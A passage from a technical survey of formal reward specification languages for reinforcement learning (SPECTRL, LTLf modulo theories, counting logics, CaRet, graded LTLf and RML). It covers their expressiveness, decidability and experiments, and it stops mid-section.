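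The list can grow without limit, because real-valued step durations allow any number of departures within one unit. Each entry acts as another clock, so the number of regions is not fixed and the product is not finite. Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list and treat any copy that does not fit as a failure. They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but not that every policy that satisfies the formula gets this return.

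In simulated control tasks, agents trained on the proposed rewards learned faster and satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than agents trained on existing rewards. One formula required the agent to return to a central region within 30 time steps of visiting a target. Only copies started in the last 30 or so steps can be unfinished, so a machine that deleted finished copies would need a list of about 30.

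## Real-valued registers in SPECTRL task monitors

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced SPECTRL, a language for describing robot control tasks, six years before timed reward machines. A compiler turns each description into a reward, using an automaton with registers that can hold any real number. During an episode, the registers record how well the robot has met each part of the task, such as how close it came to a target or an obstacle.

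### Four constructs and a monitor

The smallest part of a specification is a predicate on the environment state. Each predicate has a score that is positive exactly when the predicate is true. For "reach p", the score is 1 minus the robot's distance from p, so the robot has reached p when it is less than 1 away from it. For "avoid O", the score is the robot's distance from the obstacle O. The score of "b and c" is the smaller of the two predicates' scores, and the score of "b or c" is the larger.

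SPECTRL has four constructs. The compiler translates a specification into an automaton called a task monitor, which it assembles from the monitors for the parts:

| Construct | Meaning | What the compiler does | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| achieve b | b holds at some step | adds a transition that requires b and stores its score | the stored score |
| φ ensuring b | the agent satisfies φ, and b holds throughout | adds a register for the lowest score of b so far | the smaller of φ's reward and this register |
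| φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁, then φ₂ | links the end of φ₁'s monitor to φ₂'s, provided that φ₁'s reward is positive | the smaller of the two rewards |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one of them | merges the two initial states | that of the chosen branch |

A task monitor is a tuple ⟨Q, X, Σ, U, Δ, q₀, v₀, F, ρ⟩, where Q is a finite set of monitor states, X is a finite set of registers, Σ is a set of guards, U is a set of updates and Δ is the set of transitions. q₀ and v₀ are the initial state and register values, F is the set of final states, and ρ computes the reward from the registers at the end of the episode.

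Every state also has a loop that the agent may always take. The monitor is therefore nondeterministic, and the agent chooses a transition as part of its action. When the robot is near its target, the agent can move on at once or wait until the robot gets closer.

### Two targets and an obstacle

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach A = (0, 4) and then B = (6, 4), while avoiding the square obstacle O with 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 5. Distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The specification is

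(achieve reach A; achieve reach B) ensuring avoid O.

Register x₁ stores the score at A, x₂ the score at B, and x₃ the smallest distance from the obstacle so far.

| Step | Position | Working towards | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.1, 3.6) | A, reached | 0.6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (1.5, 2) | B | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
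| 4 | (3.5, 2.2) | B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | (5.5, 3.3) | B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | (5.9, 3.9) | B, reached | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the episode ends here, the reward is min(0.6, 0.9, 0.8) = 0.6. At step 5 the robot was already within 0.7 of B, but if it had finished then, it would have stored x₂ = 0.3 and earned only 0.3. In a longer episode x₃ would keep updating, so the robot would have to stay clear of the obstacle even after reaching B.

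The reward is the minimum of the registers, so only the lowest one affects it. Once the robot has passed A with a score of 0.6, staying more than 0.6 away from the obstacle does not increase the reward. If the specification also requires some fuel to be left, the minimum compares litres with metres, so measuring fuel in gallons instead can change which of two successful trajectories gets the higher reward.

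### Ranking the failures

Without shaping, a trajectory that ends outside a final state gets a reward of minus infinity. A robot that narrowly misses A then gets the same reward as one that never moves, so the learner can't tell from the reward which came closer. The compiler therefore derives a shaped reward from the monitor.

Let d be the number of transitions, not counting loops, on the longest path from the initial state to the monitor state in which the trajectory ends, and let D be the largest such number for any state. Let α be the best score of any guard that leads out of the current monitor state. A trajectory that ends in a non-final state earns

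(highest α since it entered that state) + 2·Cᵤ·(d − D) + Cₗ,

where Cᵤ bounds the size of α and Cₗ is a lower bound on the reward in a final state. Trajectories that end in a final state keep their original reward.

Suppose the robot in the example never gets further than 10 from either target. Then α lies between −9 and 1, and we can take Cᵤ = 9, Cₗ = 0 and D = 2. A robot that gets no closer to A than 1.5 earns −0.5 − 36 = −36.5. One that reaches A and then gets no closer to B than 3 earns −2 − 18 = −20. Every trajectory that moves on from A earns at least −27, while any that fails to reach A earns at most −35.

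Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification if and only if some sequence of monitor transitions along it earns a positive unshaped reward. They also prove that if one trajectory has a higher unshaped reward than another, it has a higher shaped reward too, and that of two trajectories ending in non-final states, the one with the larger d has at least as high a shaped reward.

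Both theorems are about single trajectories, but an agent in a random environment maximizes expected reward. Suppose a cautious policy always satisfies the specification but earns a reward of 0.1 because its route passes close to the obstacle. A bold policy earns 0.8 half the time and hits the obstacle, earning 0, the other half. The bold policy has the higher expected reward, 0.4, although it satisfies the specification half as often. A designer who wants the policy most likely to succeed therefore cannot rely on this reward to select it.

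Shaping can also lead an agent into a dead end, because going to either of two alternative targets raises d by the same amount, even if the agent cannot continue from one of them.

### The experiments

The learner was augmented random search, which randomly perturbs a policy's weights and moves them in the directions that score best. It needs only one number per episode, so it suits a reward given at the end of the episode. The policy has a small neural network for each monitor state.

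Most tests used a simulated robot that moves in the plane with a limited amount of fuel. Seven specifications combined targets, an obstacle and fuel constraints. There were three comparisons:

- TLTL, which uses the score of a temporal-logic formula directly as the reward;
- the constrained cross-entropy method, which learns under explicit constraints;
- the same monitor without shaping.

The abstract of *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* reports that SPECTRL outperformed several state-of-the-art baselines. In another test, the agent had to move a cart to position 0.5 and back to 0 while keeping the pole on it within 12 degrees of vertical. SPECTRL learned this task faster than TLTL, and the constrained method failed.

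The same group ran a harder test in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), where SPECTRL was one of the baselines for a new algorithm called DiRL. The agent had to cross a 16-room building in segments, each ending in the room diagonally opposite the current one and passing through one of the other two corner rooms on the way. The five specifications ranged from half a segment to four segments, with ten runs each. No baseline got beyond one segment, while DiRL learned good policies for all five. The number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly linearly with the number of subtasks.

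The paper attributes SPECTRL's difficulty to learning the whole task at once and not planning over the subtasks. In a building with nine rooms, the agent could go to either of two corners before a third, but a wall blocked the way from one of them to the third. SPECTRL could not learn this task, which has the kind of dead end described above. The comparison favours DiRL in one respect, because DiRL assumes that it can restart the simulator from any state it has already seen.

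### Which updates a register can have

The definition of a task monitor allows a guard to be any predicate on the environment state and register values, and an update to be any function of them. Read literally, it allows the guard "program number x₁ halts", which no computer can evaluate in general.

A register with the updates x ← x + 1 and x ← x − 1 and the guards x = 0 and x > 0 is a counter. A monitor with two such registers and one state per program line can run any two-counter program. So, as with counting reward automata, no algorithm can decide in general whether the monitor's reward can be earned, even though its arithmetic is easy to compute.

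Registers that never decrease can still simulate a two-counter program. If one register counts letters collected, another counts coffees delivered, and a guard can test whether the two are equal, then their difference acts as a counter with a zero test. Two such pairs of registers provide the two counters.

The only cycles in a compiled monitor are loops from a state to itself, and *DistSPECTRL* (2022) proves the same for a multi-agent version of the language. Banning loops through several monitor states does not help either, because the environment can supply the program's control flow. If the environment's states are the program's lines and the agent announces at each test whether the counter is zero, a single monitor state can update the registers on its loop and require every announcement to be true.

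What matters is how the registers change and what the guards can test. For a finite environment and whole-number constants, the cases are:

| Updates | Guards | Can an algorithm decide whether the reward is earnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keep, assign the current score, take a minimum or maximum | any computable comparison | yes, each register has finitely many values |
| add a positive constant, reset to zero | compare with a constant | yes, values above the largest constant are interchangeable |
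| add a positive constant | test whether two registers are equal | no, with two pairs of registers |
| add and subtract 1 | test for zero | yes with one register, no with two |

### Why compiled monitors are harmless

The compiler uses only the top row. Its updates keep a register's value, assign a new one or take a minimum. Its only guard on registers is between φ₁ and φ₂ and requires φ₁'s reward to be positive. The updates never add to a register's value, so a register can hold only its initial value or the score of some predicate in some state.

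On a grid with 100 cells, each of the three registers in the example has at most 101 values. With three monitor states, the product has at most 100 × 3 × 101³ = 309,090,300 configurations. This is large for so small a task, but it doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

Far fewer configurations are enough to decide whether the specification can be satisfied. A minimum is positive exactly when all its arguments are, so one bit per register, recording whether its value is positive, determines every guard and the sign of the final reward. That leaves 100 × 3 × 2³ = 2,400 configurations. With only finitely many bits to track, a finite automaton can recognise the trajectories that satisfy a SPECTRL specification, so no SPECTRL specification can express the strict letter task. The registers' exact values only measure how well a trajectory satisfies the specification.

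In a continuous environment, the bits still replace the registers for this purpose, but the environment has infinitely many states. Checks that involve only the specification then require guards in a decidable logic, as they do for symbolic reward machines, which read numbers without storing them.

### Which checks the authors use

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani use two of the five checks. They define the product, whose states contain the environment state, the monitor state and the register values, but sample it instead of listing its states. They also combine specifications, which is the language's purpose. They give no procedure for checking whether a reward can be earned, computing the best probability of reward or comparing two specifications, and they make no counterfactual updates.

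In a finite environment, a designer could add these checks. However, the best probability computed on the product can be too low, because the agent has to choose monitor transitions before it knows what will happen. Suppose a robot must touch a panel while staying in area 1, then reach a desk while staying in area 2, and it is standing where the areas overlap after touching the panel. With equal probability, a gust pushes it into the part that is only in area 1, from which it can return, or the part that is only in area 2. In both cases, some choice of when to switch satisfies the specification. But the agent must choose before the gust comes, so the product gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1. Converting the monitor into a deterministic one that tracks all the possible choices at once solves this problem.

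### What later work kept and dropped

DiRL keeps the language and the scores but drops the registers. Its compiler produces an abstract graph whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks of the form "get from this region to that one safely". The 2021 paper proves that a trajectory satisfies the specification if and only if it follows a path through the graph to a final vertex. The graph has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators, and it has no memory apart from the current vertex.

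The algorithm trains one policy per edge and estimates the probability that it succeeds. It then runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with edge weights of −log P to find the path with the highest product of probabilities. Scores still shape the rewards for each edge, but the overall goal is now the probability of success. The robot therefore no longer gets extra credit for a wider margin, and the bold policy above would lose to the cautious one.

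The product of the edge probabilities is a proven lower bound on the probability that the policy DiRL found satisfies the specification. For two edges with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 0.72. However, DiRL estimates the edge probabilities by sampling. A better policy could exceed the bound, so it isn't the maximum probability of reward.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define reward machines without registers and study which specifications a reward can replace. They show that, if the environment must stay unchanged, some linear temporal logic formulas have no matching reward machine with discounted rewards, meaning one whose best policies are always best for the formula.

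The group also applied abstract graphs to several agents with separate goals. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) pair the graphs of different agents to find policies that satisfy several specifications at once. They then test whether any agent could gain more than a small amount by deviating. A set of policies that passes is, with high probability, an approximate Nash equilibrium. The test only checks policies that have already been found, and it requires a finite environment and a fixed episode length.

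*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) later added a form of the inclusion check. Its tool, AutoSpec, starts from a SPECTRL specification that an agent fails to learn and rewrites the difficult edges of the specification's graph. For example, if part of a target region contains a trap, the tool can shrink the region to the part from which the agent has succeeded. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. This holds by construction for all four kinds of rewriting, so AutoSpec doesn't need an algorithm that compares two arbitrary specifications.

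## Temporal logic with data, counting and nested calls

SPECTRL replaces temporal logic with a small language of its own. Other researchers keep the operators of linear temporal logic and add conditions on numbers, operators that count events, or operators that match each call with its return. Each of these extensions has at least one version that can express the strict letter task, but they differ in how many of the five checks remain decidable.

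### Comparing a value with the next one

In LTLf, the smallest parts of a formula are named events, which are either true or false. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, replace them with conditions on data. They had in mind systems such as business processes that read and change a database. The designer first picks a theory, which fixes the kind of data and the operations on it. Linear integer arithmetic, for example, offers whole numbers with addition and comparison. A formula then has three layers:

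- Terms stand for values. They include variables, constants, sums and next(x), the value of x at the next step.
- First-order formulas compare terms, as in next(x) = x + 1, and may combine comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is".
- Temporal formulas apply X, U, F and G to first-order formulas. A quantifier may not contain a temporal operator.

For example, x = 0 ∧ ((next(x) = x + 1) U x = 42) means that x starts at 0 and rises by 1 per step until it is 42.

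The last step of a sequence has no next value, so a comparison that contains next(x) is false there. The weak version, wnext(x), makes the comparison true at that step. No sequence satisfies G(next(x) > x), because the comparison fails at the last step. G(wnext(x) > x) holds exactly when x strictly increases throughout the sequence.

All the extra power comes from these next-value terms. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante prove that without them the logic can express the same sequences of events as LTLf. With them, a formula can require an event at every even position, which LTLf cannot do. The terms even go beyond finite machines, because a variable can serve as a counter. If every step is either a letter or a coffee, this formula expresses the strict letter task:

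n = 0 ∧ ((letter ∧ next(n) = n + 1) U ((coffee ∧ next(n) = n − 1) U (coffee ∧ n = 1 ∧ last)))

Here "last" is true only at the final step. With two letters and two coffees, n takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 1, and the formula holds. The formula, not the environment, introduces n and determines how it changes.

### Searching for a satisfying sequence

To check whether any sequence of length k satisfies a formula, one can make k copies of each variable, one per step, and write all the conditions as a single first-order formula. If the theory is decidable, a solver can determine whether that first-order formula is satisfiable. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante implemented their method in BLACK, a tool that tries increasing values of k. For the example with x = 42, it can stop at length 43.

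If no sequence satisfies the formula, the search may never end. Satisfiability is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm always finds a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". No algorithm can do better in general, because formulas can describe two-counter programs. For a program line 3 that adds 1 to counter c and goes to line 4, the condition is

line = 3 → (next(c) = c + 1 ∧ next(d) = d ∧ next(line) = 4).

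If the conditions for all lines are on the left of U and "line = halt" is on the right, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the program halts.

Some unsatisfiable formulas have an obvious flaw that this search still misses. Take

x < 0 ∧ y = 1 ∧ ((next(y) > y ∧ next(x) ≤ x) U x = y).

Since x starts below zero and never rises, while y starts at 1 and always rises, they can never be equal. The basic search still tries ever longer sequences. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that stops it. After each step, the algorithm summarises what the past implies about the current values. Here the summary is "x < 0 and y > 1" after both one step and two. If the remaining obligations are also the same as before, the extra step has led to nothing new, and the algorithm abandons that line of search.

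The search must end if a formula can produce only finitely many different summaries. Geatti and colleagues prove that this is true of five kinds of formulas. In the table, "repeated conditions" are those to the left of U or inside G, which may have to hold at any number of steps.

| Restriction | Example | Why there are finitely many summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no next values | G(x + y > 0) | the values at one step do not constrain those at the next |
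| no temporal operators except F, X and weak X | F(next(x) = x + 1) | each comparison has to hold at one step at most |
| bounded lookback | p(x, next(y)) U (next(x) = x + y) | chains of values that depend on each other have a limited length |
| repeated conditions only compare variables with each other or with constants, over the rationals | (next(x) > x ∧ next(y) > y) U (x + y > 10) | finitely many variables and constants allow finitely many comparisons |
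| repeated conditions only test equality, compare with constants or test remainders, over the integers | (x − y is a multiple of 3) U (x > 42) | as above |

The letter formula satisfies none of these restrictions. Its summaries, n = 1, n = 2, n = 3 and so on, are all different. The search still immediately finds a satisfying sequence of one letter and one coffee, so being outside the table matters mainly for unsatisfiable formulas. The extra rule is correct for every formula, so a designer can run the search without first checking whether the formula is in the table.

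### Why an undecidable logic can still train an agent

During training, a monitor only has to evaluate the formula on the finite, known sequence that has just occurred, without deciding whether any sequence could satisfy it. If the environment supplies a variable, such as the distance d to a target, a labelling function can turn the comparison next(d) < d into an ordinary event, as in numeric reward machines, and the rest of the formula compiles into a finite reward machine. The monitor stores and updates the current value of any variable that the formula introduces, such as n. If the formula allows several next values, a solver can check whether some choice fits the observed sequence.

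Whether an agent can earn the reward is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the numbers come from:

| Variables | Environment | Can an algorithm decide whether the reward is earnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| supplied by the environment | finite | yes, by graph search in the product |
| supplied by the environment | continuous | not in general |
| introduced by the formula | any, even with a single state | not in general |

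In the bottom row, the formula can run a two-counter program while the environment only advances the time step. Training would then proceed normally, with a correct reward of 0 in every episode, and the designer would have no general method for determining whether a nonzero reward is hard to reach or impossible.

### A reward language without next values

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use the logic to specify rewards for continuous control. They drop the next-value terms, which they consider neither natural nor useful for rewards. The remaining logic is decidable whenever the chosen theory is. Their method has three steps:

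1. Replace each first-order formula, such as (x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.08)² < 0.03², with a single letter.
2. Compile the resulting LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton.
3. After each environment step, let a solver determine which letters are true, and move the automaton accordingly.

The result is an ordinary reward machine with the solver as its labelling function. As with the symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider, the user writes formulas instead of code, but the formulas may use more theories. In a warehouse task, for example, one condition could combine a robot's position with a box's identity number and weight. Support for next values would also have been useful. Numeric reward machines compare current and next values to reward getting closer to a target, and this comparison would have required no extra memory here.

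An agent rewarded only when it satisfies a formula rarely receives a reward, so Olivieri and colleagues combine counterfactual updates with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER). After a failed attempt, HER stores a second copy of the episode with the goal changed to the state the agent reached, which gives the agent an example of success to learn from. Here the substitute goal is a pair of environment state and automaton state. The algorithm copies each trajectory once per automaton state and applies HER to every copy, so each trajectory yields two artificial trajectories per automaton state.

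In the main experiments, a simulated car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a point or park in a given space. Olivieri and colleagues ran each of four methods 20 times per task. Plain deep learning on the product did worse than the others and failed completely on the harder tasks. Counterfactual updates alone worked well with larger automata, and HER alone helped most when the goal was hard to find. The combination was best or close to best on every task, and only it learned the hardest one, two checkpoints followed by parking. On a robot arm with two joints, no method was clearly best, though the combination learned faster on two of three tasks. All four methods used the same formulas, so the experiments measure the benefit of HER, not of the logic.

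The parking condition itself is worth checking:

|x − 0.18| + 0.2·|y − 0.14| + 0.02·|sin θ| + 0.02·|cos θ − 1| < 0.0144

A car in exactly the right position satisfies the condition even if it is about 33 degrees askew, because the weights on the angle are so small. A solver could have found this with one query for a car that is in the right position, has an angle of more than 30 degrees, and still satisfies the condition.

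### Counting up to a limit

Suppose an agent should enter the office only after it has fetched at least 1,000 coffees. In LTLf, expressing this takes 1,000 nested "eventually" operators. Counting logics attach the number to the operator. For example, F_[#coffee ≥ 1000] office means that the agent is in the office at some later step and has fetched at least 1,000 coffees by then.

This shortens the formula but not the machine, which still needs about 1,000 states. The task remains regular, and all five checks still work on the compiled machine. Their running time grows faster with the length of the formula, because each extra digit in the limit multiplies the number of states by ten. *Deterministic Temporal Logics and Interval Constraints* (2017) places satisfiability for such a logic in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, whereas satisfiability for ordinary linear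 temporal logic takes only polynomial memory. A satisfying sequence may need to go through the whole range of several counters. Checking a model against a formula also takes exponential memory in the size of the formula, but only polynomial memory in the size of the model.

### Comparing two counts

A formula that compares two counts can express the strict letter task, because the difference between the counts acts as a counter. If the difference stays bounded, a finite-state machine can track it. For example, "never deliver more than you have collected, and never hold more than five parcels" needs only seven states, six for the number of parcels held and one for failure.

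A single unbounded comparison from the start of the episode gives a one-counter machine, so an algorithm can still decide whether the reward is earnable. Comparisons that start at different steps may each need a counter of their own. Two comparisons are enough to make satisfiability undecidable. Let the events be the steps of a two-counter program, including a claim "zero₁" whenever the program finds its first counter empty. The formula

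¬F_[#add₁ ≠ #subtract₁] zero₁

rules out every false claim of this kind. Similar formulas ensure that the program subtracts only from a positive counter, do the same for the second counter, and enforce the order of the program's lines. Together, they are satisfiable exactly when the program halts.

*Counting CTL* (2012) finds the same boundary in a logic about trees of possible futures instead of single sequences. Satisfiability is undecidable once formulas may include comparisons between two counts (diagonal constraints). Without these comparisons, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete.

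### Calls, returns and the event that moves the stack

A recursive program may call a procedure many times before any of the calls returns. To find out where a particular call returns, one has to match the numbers of calls and returns in between, which is why *Logic Column 11* classes properties of this kind as nonregular. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan introduced the logic CaRet in 2004 to express them. In CaRet, every event has one of three types: call, return or internal. The match of a call is the first later return with equally many calls and returns in between. Besides the usual operators, CaRet has two that follow this structure:

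- The abstract next operator, written Xᵃ here, leads from a call to its matching return.
- The caller operator leads back to the innermost call that is still open.

*Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2021) gives total correctness as a main application. Total correctness requires every procedure called with its precondition true to return with its postcondition true. In CaRet, this is G((call ∧ pre) → Xᵃ post).

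A CaRet formula compiles into a visibly pushdown automaton, which pushes one symbol onto its stack at every call, pops one at every return unless the stack is empty, and leaves the stack unchanged at internal events. The event alone determines whether the automaton pushes or pops, but not which symbol it pushes. Alur and Madhusudan named the languages of these automata visibly pushdown languages. They lie strictly between the regular and the deterministic context-free languages, and *Timed Context-Free Temporal Logics* (2019) describes them as very similar to regular languages in tractability.

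CaRet originally described infinite runs, but training episodes are finite. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) uses a version of CaRet for finite sequences to describe requests and their responses. Two of the paper's specification types are not regular, so ordinary temporal logic cannot express them.

### What the restriction restores

Running two stack machines side by side normally takes two stacks, which makes questions about the pair undecidable. If both are visibly pushdown machines that divide events into types the same way, their stacks always have the same height, so one stack of paired symbols can replace both. For example, if one machine's stack has "red" over "blue" and the other's has "1" over "0", the combined stack has (red, 1) over (blue, 0). Saturation works on the combined machine as it does on any other machine with a single stack.

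For machines that always have exactly one possible move, the other comparisons follow:

- An agent can earn two rewards in one episode if saturation finds such a behaviour in the combined machine.
- One specification includes another unless the combined machine can reach a configuration in which only the smaller one gives a reward.
- Two specifications are equivalent if they include each other.
- The sum of two rewards is again a visibly pushdown reward.

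These searches take polynomial time in the sizes of the machines, which no known method achieves for unrestricted deterministic stack machines.

The proof that inclusion is undecidable for one-counter machines needs an event that raises one machine's counter and leaves the other's unchanged. It does not carry over to machines that divide events into the same types, because on any event either both machines push or neither does.

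Compiling a formula usually produces a nondeterministic machine, but a reward machine must be deterministic. Unlike ordinary stack machines, visibly pushdown machines can always be made deterministic, because all their possible runs have the same stack height at every step. The deterministic machine follows all runs at once by storing a set of pairs, each containing a possible state just after the innermost open call and a possible current state. If the original machine has n states, there are at most 2^(n²) such sets, or 512 when n = 3.

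Model checking also remains feasible. According to *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (2008), checking a recursive program against a CaRet formula has essentially the same complexity as checking it against a linear temporal logic formula. For a reward, a finite environment takes the place of the program, and the search uses saturation.

Restricting the machine to be visibly pushdown does not make the best probability of reward computable. The machine in the undecidability proof for recursive decision processes already meets this restriction, because writing a letter always pushes onto the stack and rolling the die always pops from it.

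### The letter task passes and the maze fails

In the letter task, let "letter" be a call, "coffee" a return and everything else internal. The task is complete when the last coffee matches the first letter:

((¬letter ∧ ¬coffee) U (letter ∧ Xᵃ last)) ∧ G(coffee → G ¬letter)

The first letter has no match if there is one coffee too few, and its match comes before the last step if there is one too many. The formula therefore holds exactly when N letters are followed by N coffees and the episode ends on the last coffee, with any number of other steps in between.

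The published counting automaton for the letter grid does not have this form. An overly permissive edge ignores a C before the B, but a C after the B lowers the counter, so the same event affects the memory in two different ways. A corrected machine that moves to a failure state when a C comes too early can pop on every C.

The maze task does not fit this form with its published labels, because the move "up" pushes on the way out but pops on the way home, where it undoes a "down". No other choice of types works. To check a path of N moves down followed by N moves up, the machine has to store the downs and compare them with the ups, so "down" must be a call and "up" a return. If the treasure lies in the other direction, the types must be reversed. The coloured doors have the same problem, because the agent passes through a red door in both directions.

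Using different events for the two directions, such as "up, outbound" and "up, homebound", fixes this. A labelling function has no memory, so it can separate the events only if the environment state shows that the treasure is gone. Otherwise, a two-state automaton can rename the events before the stack machine reads them. With separate events, the maze reward is a visibly pushdown reward, but it can be compared only with specifications that use the same names. For example, another reward might require the agent to retrace its steps after ringing a bell. Between the treasure and the bell, a move then pops in one machine and pushes in the other, so the two machines again need separate stacks.

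### Degrees of truth

LTLf[F] has the same operators as LTLf but gives every formula a value between 0 and 1. As in SPECTRL, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, while negation turns v into 1 − v. F φ takes the highest value of φ from now on, and G φ the lowest. Suppose the coffee's quality scores 0.8 at step 1, the agent's closeness to the office scores 0.9 at step 3, and all other scores are 0. Then F(coffee ∧ F office) has the value 0.8.

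The grades add no unbounded memory. The formula above has a value of at least 0.8 exactly when an ordinary LTLf formula holds whose events are "the coffee score is at least 0.8" and "the office score is at least 0.8". (A negated event ¬p becomes "p is at most 0.2".) The same translation works for every other threshold, so for any given value, a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that reach it. In a finite environment only finitely many values can occur, so one finite reward machine can output the exact value. If all scores are 0 or 1, the logic is the same as LTLf, which cannot express the strict letter task.

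Grades can also depend on time. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), the value of "eventually" is multiplied by λ for each step of delay. With λ = 0.9, reaching the office at step 3 is worth 0.729. A reward machine gives this value in increments. The reward after n steps is the increase in the formula's value divided by λⁿ, so the discounted total equals the formula's value.

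Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, compile LTLf[F] formulas into monitors with registers for the highest and lowest scores so far. They prove that the number of monitor states grows linearly with the size of the formula. This count excludes the register contents, which make up nearly all of the monitor's memory. The monitor's state changes in the same way whatever happens in the environment.

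Adalat and Belardinelli's product has the same gap, because it pairs the environment state with the monitor state and omits the registers. They claim that a policy over these pairs is sufficient. Suppose two agents enter the office at the same moment and only one of them has been to the coffee machine. For the formula F coffee, both agents are in the same pair, but the one that has been to the coffee machine earns 1 and the other earns 0. The reward is therefore not a function of the pair, and the state must include the registers for the theorem to hold.

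The published construction also appears to get nested operators wrong. For F(coffee ∧ F office), it combines the current coffee score with the best office score so far. In the three-cell building, an agent that fetches coffee at step 1 and reaches the office at step 3 receives no reward, because the coffee score is back at 0 by step 3. An agent that visits the office first and then the coffee machine receives a reward of 1. A correct monitor would store the best coffee score so far as c and update the reward r to the larger of r and min(c, current office score). With scores of 0 and 1, searching the original monitor and the LTLf automaton side by side would find the difference within three steps.

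The experiments cover 12 standard environments and compare the graded monitors with Boolean ones and with hand-written rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli measured task completion in per cent with a separate score that the agents never saw, averaged over training. Six of the results are:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
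| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The graded monitor beat the Boolean one everywhere except on Frozen Lake, though often by only a point or two. The gains were largest in continuous control, where a score such as the height of the pendulum shows progress. On small grids, distance scores ignore obstacles and can lead the agent the wrong way. The large gap on Acrobot is not due to the grades alone, because the graded specification also rewarded upward speed and gave the goal five times the weight. The Acrobot and CartPole formulas do not require events to happen in a particular order, so those tests could not reveal the problem with nested operators.

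## Rewards written in the Runtime Monitoring Language

Runtime verification checks a program's behaviour while it runs. It only has to evaluate a specification on one sequence of events, so its languages can be very expressive. Donnelly and colleagues, at Imperial College London and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, use one of them, the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), to write rewards. In *RML*, Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues describe the language as simple but able to express properties beyond the context-free languages. A compiler turns each specification into a monitor, a program that reads events one at a time and reports whether they conform to it.

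### Event types, operators and parameters

An event in RML is a set of named values, such as {action: "move", direction: "north", distance: 3}. An event type is a pattern. The type move(x, y), defined as {action: "move", direction: x, distance: y}, matches the event above and sets x to "north" and y to 3. Event types serve as a labelling function, but their labels can carry values from an infinite range. Event types can also include numeric conditions. In an example from the guide to RML, a queue must return a number at least as large as a given one.

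Operators combine event types into specifications:

- Sequence: "coffee office" means a coffee and then the office.
- Choice: φ ∨ ψ accepts what either side accepts, with an exception described below.
- Interleaving: φ | ψ mixes a sequence from φ with one from ψ and keeps the order within each.
- Intersection: φ ∧ ψ requires both.
- Filter: coffee ≫ φ checks only the coffee events against φ and ignores the rest.

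The constant "empty" accepts only the empty sequence, "all" accepts everything and "none" accepts nothing. Definitions may refer to themselves.

Two kinds of parameters carry values forward. A "let" variable takes its value from an event, as in

{let x, y; move(x, y) if x = "north" then move("south", y) else move("north", y)}

which accepts "north 3, south 3" but not "north 3, south 2". An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each distance. A generic parameter takes its value from a calculation, such as n + 1.

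### Rewriting the letter task event by event

Donnelly and colleagues give a specification for N events of one kind followed by N of another. With letters and coffees as the two kinds, it is the strict letter task:

- Main = A⟨1⟩
- A⟨n⟩ = letter (A⟨n+1⟩ ∨ B⟨n−1⟩)
- B⟨n⟩ = if n > 0 then coffee B⟨n−1⟩ else coffee

The monitor stores only the part of the specification that the remaining events still have to satisfy, and it rewrites this part after each event. With two letters and two coffees, the run goes as follows.

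| Event | Specification left | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | A⟨1⟩ | |
| letter | A⟨2⟩ ∨ B⟨0⟩ | Currently False |
| letter | A⟨3⟩ ∨ B⟨1⟩ | Currently False |
| coffee | B⟨0⟩ | Currently False |
| coffee | empty | Currently True |

At the first coffee, the monitor tries A⟨3⟩, which fails because it has to start with a letter, and then B⟨1⟩. Since 1 > 0, B⟨1⟩ stands for "coffee B⟨0⟩", so the coffee matches and B⟨0⟩ is left. A third coffee at the end would produce the verdict False. A step into an empty corridor would also produce False, because the specification does not mention such steps. Putting the filter "letter or coffee" in front of the specification removes these steps before they reach it.

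The same mechanism can express tasks that no single stack can. Suppose an agent has to serve visitors in the order in which they arrived. A specification for queues from Franceschini (2020), in *RML*, carries over directly:

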